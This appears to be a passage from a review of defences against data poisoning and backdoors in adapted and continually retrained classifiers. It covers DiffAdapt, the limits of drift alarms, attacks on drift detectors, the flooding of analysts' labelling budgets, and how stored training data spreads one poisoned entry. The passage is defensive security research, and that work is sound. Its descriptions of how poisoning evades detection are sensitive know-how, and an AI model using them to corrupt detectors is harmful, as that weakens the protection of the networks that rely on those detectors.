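DiffAdapt, the defence by Sheng and colleagues, first adapts a model in the usual way and then adds random noise to every target sample. The model's predictions tend to change less for poisoned samples than for clean ones, because the hidden pattern and the image's real content both indicate the same class. DiffAdapt gives such samples less weight and adapts a second model from scratch. In the experiment above, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 78% to 32% but lowered normal accuracy from 86.1% to 82.8%.

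The method averages the weights over all samples with the same pseudo-label, so it down-weights whole classes at a time. With 31 kinds of object, this affects only a small part of the data, but in intrusion detection with only "benign" and "attack" classes, it would reduce the influence of all benign flows or all attacks and so change the class balance that the adaptation depends on.

Drift alarms are a poor substitute for a poisoning check. *Online AutoML* (2026) compared the two in an intrusion detector for connected devices. None of the drift alarms coincided with samples whose labels the attack had flipped, and few coincided with samples to which it had added noise (one of 24 alarms in one test). Attackers can also target the drift detectors themselves. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks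 designed for malware classifiers work differently against the accompanying drift detectors, so an attack's results against a classifier do not predict its results against the detector.

Human labelling helps, but attackers can influence which samples an analyst sees. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that someone could mislead NetGuard's selection step or poison its synthetic data. The selection step gives higher scores to traffic that is common now but was rare before, so a flood of odd but harmless flows could use up the labelling budget.

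How long poisoned data affects a detector depends on which data the system keeps for later training. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that many continually updated detectors store past examples and retrain on them at every update, so a single corrupted entry affects all later versions. LFreeDA restarts each month from the old labelled malware, so a poisoned month affects only one version of the detector, provided that nobody has tampered with the old data.
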